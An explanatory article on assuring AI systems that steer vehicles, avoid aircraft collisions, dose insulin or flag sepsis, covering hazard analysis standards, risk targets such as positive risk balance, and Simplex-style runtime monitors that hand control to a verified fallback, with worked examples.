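# Verifying AI systems that control navigation or health decisions: testing, debugging and backups

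## What high-stakes AI systems decide and why trust in them needs evidence

Verifying an AI system that steers a vehicle or guides medical treatment means showing, before release and throughout its use, that it is safe enough for the job. Engineers have done this for conventional software for decades. The newer difficulty is the *learned component*, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data rather than wrote as rules. Learned components now detect pedestrians for driverless cars and estimate which hospital patients are getting worse, and the older methods can check only part of what they do.

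### Four systems

A driverless taxi turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration many times a second. At motorway speed, a wrong choice can end in a collision within a second or two, and nobody in the car is there to take over. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, employs remote staff, but they do not watch the cars continuously, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They respond to requests from the driving software, which can reject their answers. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, roughly one person for every 43 cars. The median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds from centres in the United States and 250 from those abroad. A car at 100 km/h travels about 4 and 7 metres in those times, before anyone has looked at the picture. Only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends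 use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Remote staff can therefore help a car that has stopped or asked for advice, but they offer little protection against an error that the software does not flag. Bad advice is also a risk. After an inquiry into seven operators, Senator Markey's office reported that every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on this.

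An aircraft collision-avoidance adviser tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb or descend (or, in a version for drones, advises a turn). According to an *ACAS Safety Letter* on an older system, TCAS II version 7.0, the order to manoeuvre comes between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, the pilot must follow the advice at once, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, explains in a letter that when both aircraft carry the equipment, the two units coordinate their advice, so a pilot who does the opposite may reduce the separation. The controller must not try to change the manoeuvre either. Because the rules require people to defer to the system, strong evidence that its advice is sound is especially important.

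An automated insulin pump adjusts the flow of insulin to a person with diabetes, using glucose readings that a sensor under the skin takes every few minutes. Harm takes longer here, from tens of minutes to hours, but nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. The wearer can stop the pump and eat sugar if they are awake and notice the problem. At night that depends on an alarm or someone else in the house. Many commercial pumps calculate the dose with a written control equation and fit only some of its values to the wearer, so they are AI only in a loose sense.

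A hospital sepsis model warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software computes a risk score from vital signs and laboratory results and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Doctors and nurses decide on treatment over minutes or hours. They can dismiss a false alert, though doing so takes some attention. A missing alert is much harder for them to correct, because nothing prompts them to act while the patient deteriorates.

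A person could in theory intervene in all four cases, but EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told a conference of Asia-Pacific authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover, and authorities should ask whether a person can realistically fill that role when operations are abnormal.

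### Learned components and written code

Collision avoidance allows a rare direct comparison between explicit tables and neural networks, because researchers trained networks to imitate the tables' decision logic. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, looks up its advice in tables. Its designers computed in advance the expected penalty for each possible piece of advice in each situation. A situation consists of the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its heading, the two speeds, the time left before vertical separation is lost, and the advice last given. There are five tables, one for each previous piece of advice, and each covers nearly 90 million situations. The advice is always one of five options: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Anyone with a copy of the tables can look up what the system will advise. But the tables were too large for the avionics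 of the time, and *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed networks as a compact substitute.

The best-known version uses 45 small networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Each network has about 13,000 fitted numbers, for a total of about 600,000, and none of them is a readable rule such as "if the intruder is close on the left, turn right". A programmer who reviews the code finds a short routine that repeatedly multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. Code review can show that this routine is correct, as can a unit test, which runs a small piece of code on an input with a known answer, but both checks would still pass if someone had scrambled the 600,000 numbers.

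*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the tables, situation by situation. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of situations where the table reports no conflict, but in only 57 to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. An overall average hides this difference, because if nineteen in twenty situations needed no turn, for example, the network that did worst on turns would still agree with the tables in about 96% of all situations.

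This finding calls for some caution because it comes from a preprint that proposes a rival way to compress the tables. It also counts a weak left as an error where the table has a strong left, so an error need not lead to a collision. The 2018 paper reported that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation. Both results can be true, because the preprint measured agreement with the table and the 2018 paper measured how encounters turn out. Still, an engineer who had seen only the simulations would not know how often the networks depart from the logic they are meant to reproduce.

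Small changes in the input can also cause problems. The table's advice switches between neighbouring situations too, but its switching points are on record. A network's switching points depend on how it was fitted, and Boniol and colleagues note that small variations can produce inconsistent or wrong advice, typically in confined regions that are hard to approximate. A fixed network will usually repeat the same mistake on the same input, but nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause mistakes.

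Engineers can at least compare ACAS Xu against a table, but most systems, such as sepsis models and pedestrian detectors, have no such reference. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply labelled examples, which serve as part of the requirements. EASA therefore concludes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. Suppose the labels for a sepsis model record when a doctor entered the diagnosis. The model then learns to predict the entry, which may come hours after the patient fell ill, and no reviewer will find that mistake in the code.

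Training data also don't cover every case. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical classifier that does well on samples resembling its training set and poorly on samples with features that were rare in that set. Written rules fail on unforeseen cases too, but a reader can trace what they will do there, whereas people usually have to run a learned component to find out.

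### The terms

*Assurance* is all the work that produces justified confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. For a sepsis model, that work runs from checking the labels to counting the patients the model misses after release. How much assurance a system needs depends on how heavily people rely on its output. EASA suggests that a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its results, but that it does need qualification if people rely on it unchecked in safety-related work.

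*Verification* means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Comparing the networks with the tables is verification, because the networks were required to give the same advice as the tables. *Validation* means checking that the requirements and the system serve the real need in real conditions. A network could match the table perfectly and still fail validation if the table gave bad advice in real traffic. Requirements for self-driving cars can also fall short in real conditions. In December 2025, Waymo reported a defect to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded in its stop arm. Waymo also wrote in the report that it had designed the cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. That feature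 may or may not have caused the defect, but a car can meet such a requirement by getting out of the way, which is wrong while children are crossing.

*Operating limits* are the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers of automated vehicles call these the "operational design domain", and medical regulators call them the "intended use". In November 2026 Waymo narrowed its limits by taking its cars off US freeways. A *fallback* is whatever takes over when the main system fails or leaves those limits. It can be a simpler controller, a safe stop, a person or a manual procedure. For example, an insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor typically goes back to a preset rate.

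*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. People who *overtrust* a system expect more than it can do, and they misuse it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. *Undertrust*, which Lee and See call "distrust", means trusting a system less than its abilities justify. It leads people to leave useful systems idle, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers.

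Lee and See also ask how finely trust varies with capability, across functions and over time. This is demanding for passengers in a driverless taxi, who would need to trust the car differently on a city street and beside freeway roadworks, and to revise that trust after a software update they never noticed.

*Warranted trust* is reliance that matches what the evidence shows a system can do. Jacovi and colleagues define it causally. In their account, trusting a system always means trusting it to keep a stated "contract", such as detecting sepsis in adult patients on a general ward. The trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it, so that making the system worse would, at least in theory, lower the trust. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, handicapping the model, and measuring trust again. If a polished screen produced the trust, that trust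 will not change. They cite a case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy. By this definition, even trust in a good system is unwarranted if people trust it for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

### The argument from inspection, experience and evidence

The case for assurance as the basis of trust can be set out like this:

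- **P1:** The people who rely on such a system cannot inspect it and see that it is safe.
- **P2:** A run of good experience says little about rare failures.
- **P3:** Without inspection or experience to go on, reliance is justified only by evidence that someone has tested the system, that faults get prompt repair, and that a backup limits the harm in the meantime.
- **Conclusion:** Warranted trust in such a system depends on its assurance.

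P1 is clearly true of passengers and patients, and a good explanation of the software may not change this. Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for trust based on a model's reasoning: the user must understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning must match what the user already considers sound. A patient who does not know how experts recognise sepsis cannot judge a model's reasoning, even if the model is simple enough to read. Specialists are better able to judge it, but even they cannot understand a model by reading 600,000 fitted numbers.

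A fault can be too rare for most riders to encounter and still occur regularly across a fleet. Waymo reports over 400,000 rides a week. At that rate, a fault that affects one ride in 400,000 would occur about once a week, while a person who rode once a day would wait about 1,100 years, on average, to experience it. Faults can also depend on very specific circumstances. One recall in November 2026 followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

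A fleet's record differs from one passenger's experience, as a defender of experience could point out. Waymo says that its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks and greatly reduce injury-causing crashes. Jacovi and colleagues count data from real use among the proper grounds for trust, and as the most realistic of them, although nobody controls which situations it contains. But a fleet's record only becomes evidence when somebody collects it, counts the failures honestly and compares them with failures under similar conditions. That work is part of assurance, so the reply does not refute P2 for the individual user.

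P3 has three parts because each covers a gap in the others. Tests cannot cover every situation, so some faults will appear in service. Repairs take time, so something has to limit the harm until they are done. The freeway case shows all three problems. In July 2026 Waymo reported, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In November, after further incidents, California barred the cars from its freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's two recalls that month covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo had not finished a remedy for the one over closed freeway lanes, so protecting people depended on keeping the cars off freeways.

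Trusting a repair also requires evidence that it works. Waymo released an update for the school-bus fault in late 2025, and NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether it had worked. The Straits Times reported that most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place.

### The objection from drugs and aircraft

People take medicines whose chemistry they can't explain and board aircraft without thinking about the flight-control software. Even specialists are unsure how some drugs work. If this trust is reasonable, asking for special evidence about AI looks like a double standard.

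The usual view is that non-experts rely on institutions to check AI systems for them. Lee and See similarly observe that the public trusts engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of any particular engineer's ability. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust by proxy, in which non-experts base their own judgement on an expert's. The collision-avoidance adviser already works this way. An EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, specifies which versions of the logic large aeroplanes must carry, and passengers don't need to know about it. Drug trials also show that good evidence about results can substitute for understanding, even among experts.

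The objection is no reason to drop the demand for evidence, since other people do the work of meeting that demand for drugs and aircraft. But it does raise the question of whether the institutions deserve trust, and the causal test of warranted trust applies to them too: would the system have been denied approval, or lost it, if it had been worse? California's freeway ban is some evidence that a regulator's decisions can respond to performance, though the ban came only after the incidents.

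The comparison also has limits for learned systems. An approved tablet stays the same compound, while a software update can change a whole fleet's behaviour in days. Regulators are also still writing their rules. EASA published its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and the latest issue of its guidance, from June 2026, is also a proposal.

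## Setting the limits of use and the safety target

Before testing a driverless taxi or an insulin controller, developers have to write down its operating limits and how much harm is tolerable within them. They then list the hazards that can arise within those limits, rate each one, and write a requirement for it that is precise enough for a test to show whether the system meets it.

A system's operating limits can be stated briefly. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that when Waymo started driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix, its service avoided freeways and parking lots in dense urban areas. A fuller statement would also give the area, speeds, weather and hours. For an insulin controller, the intended use would specify who may wear it and which sensor and insulin it works with.

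Some limits are easy to enforce. For example, a car can stay inside a boundary by comparing its position with a map. Limits on roadworks are harder to enforce because roadworks can appear overnight. Even if the limits exclude closed lanes, the car must still recognise a closed lane to stay out of it.

### A driverless taxi meets a closed lane

Suppose the limits of use allow driving on freeways at up to 100 km/h. Cones close the right-hand lane, and people are working behind them. The hazard is a car travelling at speed in the closed lane, and the harm is a collision with a worker or a machine. Separating the two helps because a company can count entries into closed lanes long before a car hits anyone.

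ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, rates a hazard in three ways. *Severity* is how bad the injuries could be, and a worker hit at 100 km/h puts it at the top of the scale. *Exposure* is how often the vehicle is in the situation, whether or not anything goes wrong there. *Controllability* is how easily the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. The taxi has no driver, and a worker facing away from traffic can do little, so controllability gets the worst rating too. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, where D demands the most rigorous development. (Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.)

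The exposure rating can understate a fleet's risk because the standard applies it to one vehicle. If there is one closed lane in every 10,000 miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year meets about one a year. Even with the worst severity and controllability ratings, that exposure would give only level A or B. But a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets 400 a week. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe Waymo's criteria for approving a release and treat the size of the deployment as part of the context for judging risk.

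The next step is to write a requirement that can be tested. "The car shall handle roadworks safely" is too vague. A better version, with an invented distance, would be, "At 100 km/h, the car shall detect a coned-off lane at least 150 metres ahead, and leave the lane or stop before the first cone." The distance is based on braking: a car at 100 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. A half-second delay adds 14 metres, and the rest is margin. A tester can put out cones and measure whether the car meets the requirement. A second requirement would cap how often the car may fail, for example once in 10,000 closed lanes.

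Each requirement can create a new hazard. For example, a car that stops whenever it is unsure may end up stationary in fast traffic. Favarò and colleagues use a separate criterion for this that compares the predicted rates of improper stops, strandings and slowings with target rates, including near routes that allow high speeds.

### An insulin controller receives a false reading

The figures in this example are also invented. A wearer is asleep with a true glucose level of 110 mg/dL, but the sensor reports 250. The controller aims for 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50, so it calculates a correction of (250 − 110) / 50 = 2.8 units. That is enough to lower glucose by 140, more than the wearer's true level of 110. The body resists such a fall, and many controllers spread a correction over time, but a wearer who slept through the alarms could still have a seizure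 or die.

For medical devices, the risk management standard for this analysis is ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Its annexes suggest splitting the probability into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. For a wearable sensor, the manufacturer can estimate how often readings are far too high by comparing them with blood tests. The chance that such a reading leads to harm depends on factors such as whether the wearer wakes up and whether anyone else is in the house.

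One requirement could be that if two glucose readings taken five minutes apart differ by more than 40 mg/dL, the controller must return to the preset insulin rate until a finger-prick test confirms the level. More sensor readings would not be enough, because a faulty sensor can keep reporting the same wrong value, such as 250 mg/dL. Engineers could test the rule by inserting false jumps into recorded overnight readings and replaying them.

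The rule would still miss a sensor that drifts upwards over six hours, so the controller also needs a cap on the extra insulin it can deliver in, say, any two hours. After a real rise in glucose, either rule may leave the wearer with too little insulin, and their glucose may stay high for hours. A false low reading can do the same, because the controller then cuts insulin that the wearer needs. People can cause such a reading by pressing on their sensor while they sleep. The tests therefore have to cover errors in both directions.

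### Broken parts and inadequate designs

A car can enter a closed lane because a camera fails or a loose connector interrupts a steering command. ISO 26262 covers hazards like these, which come from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems.

The car can also enter the lane with every part working as designed. The network's training data may not have included cones in that arrangement, or the planning software may have given more weight to keeping clear of a lorry than to staying out of the lane. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as hazards like these. By Waymo's own account, its freeway construction-zone fault was such a hazard.

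Hardware faults and flaws in design or training need different remedies. A second camera protects against a broken camera, but it helps little if both cameras feed networks trained on the same incomplete images. Manufacturers can estimate a connector's failure rate on a test bench, but they can't do the same for a layout of traffic cones that nobody anticipated. A hardware fault can corrupt a learned component's numbers, but most of the component's dangerous errors probably come from its design and training. Favarò and colleagues look for both kinds of cause. They list "insufficiency of specification" separately, for cases where the developers' description of what the system should do was incomplete or wrong.

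Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer uses one process to list hazards in both normal use and fault conditions, so the same file would cover a broken glucose transmitter and a working sensor pressed under a sleeping person. The standard doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk, so the manufacturer sets its own criteria and may weigh any remaining risk that exceeds them against the medical benefit. This comparison matters for insulin dosing because people who calculate their own doses also make mistakes.

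### The FDA's two-axis scheme

The US FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests a way to rate medical devices that use generative AI. The paper has no regulatory force. Its proposal would not cover an insulin controller that runs on a control equation or a sepsis model that only computes a score, but the same approach can be used for both.

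One axis is how independently the device acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for future heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

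The other axis ranks the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Advice can also rank high. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on adjusting background insulin sits high on the grid, while advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy sits low. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive.

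Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, argues that the scheme mirrors ISO 14971, with independence standing in for the probability of harm and consequences for its severity. The match is only approximate. Greater independence raises the chance that an error reaches the patient before anyone catches it, but the probability of harm in ISO 14971 also depends on how often the device is wrong, and an autonomous device may be wrong less often than one that only advises. A team that used the grid alone could therefore rate an accurate device and an inaccurate one the same.

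The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on them. It also fears that a small difference in how a device is described could bring a much larger regulatory burden, and that manufacturers would design around the boundary. The Chamber's members would bear that burden, but its complaint about placement seems fair, because the line between informing and directing is blurry and a single conversation can move from one to the other. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA has not said how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring, or how the grid relates to its existing device classes, from Class I (low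 risk) to Class III (high risk).

### Safer than people on average

Rating hazards does not determine how much risk is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that a vehicle cannot be risk-free in an open world where developers cannot foresee every scenario. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

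The most intuitive target is for the system to cause less harm than the people it replaces, which engineers call a *positive risk balance*. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that an ethics commission of the German transport ministry adopted this target in 2017 and that the German car industry has followed it since. The paper also describes a report by Kalra and Groves, who argued that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should already be on the road, because waiting for better ones leads to more deaths. For medical devices with open-ended outputs, the FDA's paper tentatively suggests a similar benchmark, a median practising clinician.

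It is difficult to compare the safety of self-driving cars and human drivers fairly. Koopman and Widen imagine a new robotaxi on empty city streets in good weather. The human average includes drunk drivers and trips in snow, at twilight and on dangerous roads, in cars that are 12 years old on average. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by about a factor of five with road type alone. Safety equipment also affects the comparison. Automatic emergency braking might make a new self-driving car safer than the average car on the road, even if it is more dangerous than the same car driven by a person.

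Better data could fix much of that, but it would not answer the more serious objection that an average ignores who gets hurt and how. Koopman and Widen ask readers to imagine that road deaths fall by half, but that everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that, even though the average would be much better.

Averages can also hide a hazard that keeps recurring. The figures here are invented:

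- A fleet drives 4 million miles a week and meets one closed lane per 10,000 miles, so it meets 400 a week.
- It enters 1% of them, which makes 4 entries a week.
- One entry in 1,000 injures someone, which makes 0.004 injuries a week, or one in about 250 weeks.

The fleet would enter closed lanes about 208 times a year, but in roughly four years out of five nobody would be hurt, so an analyst with only the injury statistics would see nothing wrong.

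The argument for the average target is reasonable if the figure of one injury per 1,000 entries is correct. One injury in nearly five years would be a small share of the harm that a fleet of this size is likely to cause, and engineers might save more people by working on junctions. But the company would need thousands of entries to measure the injury rate well, and the rate could change. If the fleet moved to faster roads where one entry in 20 caused an injury, the same four entries a week would injure someone every five weeks. The workers behind the cones would also bear the extra risk while gaining little from the taxi service. A limit on entries would give the company grounds to act within weeks.

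### No unreasonable risk from any single hazard

A per-hazard target limits the risk from each hazard. The approach comes from car safety standards. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes avoiding such risk as central to ISO 21448 too. Safety recalls work in a similar way. Waymo had to recall its cars over their behaviour around school buses, even though it claimed that they crashed less than human drivers.

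ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards, which leaves engineers without a number. Even if they agreed on one, small risks would still add up. The closed-lane hazard in the example causes one injury per billion miles, but a thousand hazards of that size would cause one per million miles. A car could meet every individual limit without anyone checking whether its total injury rate was better or worse than that of human drivers. A team also cannot set a limit for a hazard it has not listed, whereas the average includes crashes from any cause.

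### Requiring both

Each target covers a weakness in the other, and many specialists want both. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo call the choice between them a false one. Koopman and Widen, who often criticize the industry, agree that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They would add conditions, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and not driving in ways that would be negligent for a human driver.

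The main objection is that the targets can conflict. Suppose a fleet halves injuries overall but exceeds its limit on entering closed lanes. Keeping it off the road until it meets that limit would mean more injuries, the harm Kalra and Groves warned about. Favarò and colleagues do not publish numerical targets, and they say that industry and regulators still need to agree on minimum benchmarks. Until they do, a company that claims to meet both targets has largely set those targets itself.

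A taxi company can partly avoid a hazard by narrowing its fleet's operating limits. It can leave the roads where the hazard arises and keep driving elsewhere, as Waymo did when it withdrew from freeways. The drawback is that some passengers will make the same trips with human drivers. The makers of an insulin controller have fewer options. They could exclude sleep from the intended use, but wearers are least able to manage their glucose themselves at night.

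## Designing a monitor that hands control to a simpler system

Narrower operating limits remove some hazards, but a taxi on permitted streets still meets parked lorries, and its learned component may miss one. Engineers usually can't prove that the component never errs, so they can arrange for a simpler system to take over in time, an approach called *runtime assurance*. Its best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, calls it a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

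Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Bubble sort is slow, but programmers can prove that it works. Suppose they also have a fast program that they can't verify. They let it rearrange the list but not alter any item, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, bubble sort sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

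Driving is harder because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha proposes checking the state the command would lead to. The monitor allows a doubtful command as long as the simple controller could still bring the car back to safety afterwards.

### The handover, step by step

In a car, the *advanced controller* would be the learned driving software, which is capable but unproven. The *baseline controller* is simple enough to verify and might only brake in a straight line. A *monitor* tracks the car's speed and the gap ahead, and a *switching rule* determines which controller's commands reach the brakes and steering.

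*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines an *admissible* state as one that satisfies every safety constraint. A state is *recoverable* if the baseline controller can take over there and keep the system in recoverable states. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) five metres behind a parked lorry is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time. The monitor therefore has to hand over control while the state is still recoverable.

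Each cycle goes like this:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out which states the car could reach before the next check if it carried out the command.
3. If all of them are recoverable, the car carries out the command.
4. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over.

The safety proof is that the car starts in a recoverable state and every cycle leaves it in one, whether the car follows a command that passed the check or the baseline controller. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller chooses its commands, so it would hold even if they were random. This makes the design attractive for components that nobody can fully analyse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models, but it is a research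 agenda rather than a test.

The proof does depend on several other conditions:

- The baseline controller can keep the system safe from every state that the designers count as recoverable.
- The system starts in one of those states.
- The monitor's measurements are correct, and its predictions allow for the worst that the advanced controller could do before the next check.
- Faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the monitor, the switch or the baseline controller. Sha calls this "protection".
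- The monitor and the baseline controller always run on time, and keep working through every fault that the designers have allowed for.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows why hardware protection matters. Earlier machines from the same manufacturer had hardware interlocks, which blocked the beam if the machine was in a dangerous configuration. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software alone. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. The older Therac-20 had one of the same software faults, but its interlocks prevented overdoses.

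Engineers disagree about how much they must prove in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. Another makes no assumptions about the backup. Instead, the system keeps computing safe escape paths as it runs and can always revert to the latest one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design of this kind is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks keep groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands. With this design, engineers can use a backup that is too complex to verify, but they must rely on the system's check of each path.

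### A switching rule for a car

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a parked lorry. It brakes at 6 m/s², after a delay of 0.3 seconds.

- During the delay it covers 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 metres.
- While braking it covers 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.
- In total it needs 23.25 metres.

A monitor that checked continuously could wait to switch until the gap was 23.25 metres. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the gap could be slightly larger than that at one check, and the car would travel another 1.5 metres before the next, so it has to switch at 24.75 metres. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as a common technique, in which designers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on the length of the time step and the fastest the state can change.

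The figure of 24.75 metres assumes that the car holds its speed until the brakes engage, but a learned component that can do anything might accelerate in that time. If the car gained speed at 3 m/s² for the whole 0.4 seconds, it would reach 16.2 m/s and need about 28.1 metres to stop. Designers can use the larger figure or limit acceleration when an obstacle is near.

The road surface matters even more. If a wet road allows braking at only 3 m/s², the car needs 43.5 metres to stop, even if it holds a constant speed until it brakes. With the rule still set to 24.75 metres, it could hit the lorry at about 38 km/h. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false.

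Other systems need more mathematics. A *barrier certificate* is a function of the system's state that engineers use to prove that the baseline controller keeps the system safe. For the braking car, one such function is the gap minus v²/12, where v is the speed in m/s. Both terms shrink at the same rate, so their difference stays constant, and if it starts positive, the car stops short of the lorry. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents an automated way to derive the switching conditions from such a function. It uses a Taylor expansion to approximate how the function changes over a short time, and the resulting conditions take little computation.

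### The cost of a wider margin

A designer could use the wet-road distance all the time. The drawback is that the car would then often stop when the learned component was about to avoid the obstacle anyway. Suppose that cars approach a parked lorry 1,000 times on a dry road. In 999 cases the learned planner would change lanes in time, and in one it would hit the lorry. The numbers in this table are invented:

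| Gap at which the rule switches | Cars still in the lane | Needless stops | Collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.75 m | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 m | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| 43.5 m | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The widest margin is the only one of the three that works on a wet road, but on a dry road it adds 97 needless stops without preventing any more collisions. The margin could vary with the measured grip of the road, but safety would then depend on that measurement too. Needless stops are also risky, because another car may run into the back of the taxi.

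A simpler backup can also limit how the main system is used, as Sha's example of the Boeing 777 shows. The aircraft's normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise, even if the normal controller could handle more.

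### A fighter aircraft and an insulin pump

In the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, the pilot takes the role of the unproven controller. The computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. The pilot has control as long as the path clears the ground by a set margin. When the clearance is about to fall below that margin, the computer flies the escape manoeuvre and then returns control. Its designers made it act late because pilots who train at low altitude would switch off a system that kept interfering. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona. The system depends on its map, so it doesn't protect against hitting masts missing from the map.

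The insulin pump returns to a preset rate in a similar way. It typically waits a short time after losing its glucose data, then switches to that rate, which the wearer has usually agreed with a clinician. The switching rule is simple because the pump can easily detect that readings have stopped.

The preset rate is a weaker backup than a car's brakes because it ignores the wearer's current glucose. Suppose the controller has stopped the insulin because glucose is falling, and the backup then restarts it at a preset 0.8 units an hour. Each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL for the wearer in the earlier example, so an hour at that rate would eventually leave glucose 40 mg/dL lower than if no insulin were given. A designer could reduce this risk by using the lower of the preset rate and the recent automated rate. The handover rule also does not help with the false reading of 250 mg/dL, because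 a faulty sensor that keeps transmitting does not trigger it.

Both systems return control once the problem is over. By contrast, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently, and that they found little work on switching back. Their design can return control to a neural controller and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action. They tested the design on several systems, including a simple artificial pancreas.

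### Faults that the rule does not cover

A braking rule would not stop a car from entering an empty closed lane, because the car may have plenty of room to stop. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested faults of this kind in a driving simulator by making the planner skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or choose routes it could not finish on its remaining fuel. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs, and the car completed about 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. When the monitor also predicted whether the mission could still succeed, the car completed about 73%.

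The fallback, a baseline controller that followed the lane and slowed down, activated in all 30 of the remaining failures. Of these, 24 involved a breach of driving safety, which suggests that this response was often inadequate in dense traffic. A better monitor would not have fixed that, because the controller could not keep the car safe in the states where it took over.

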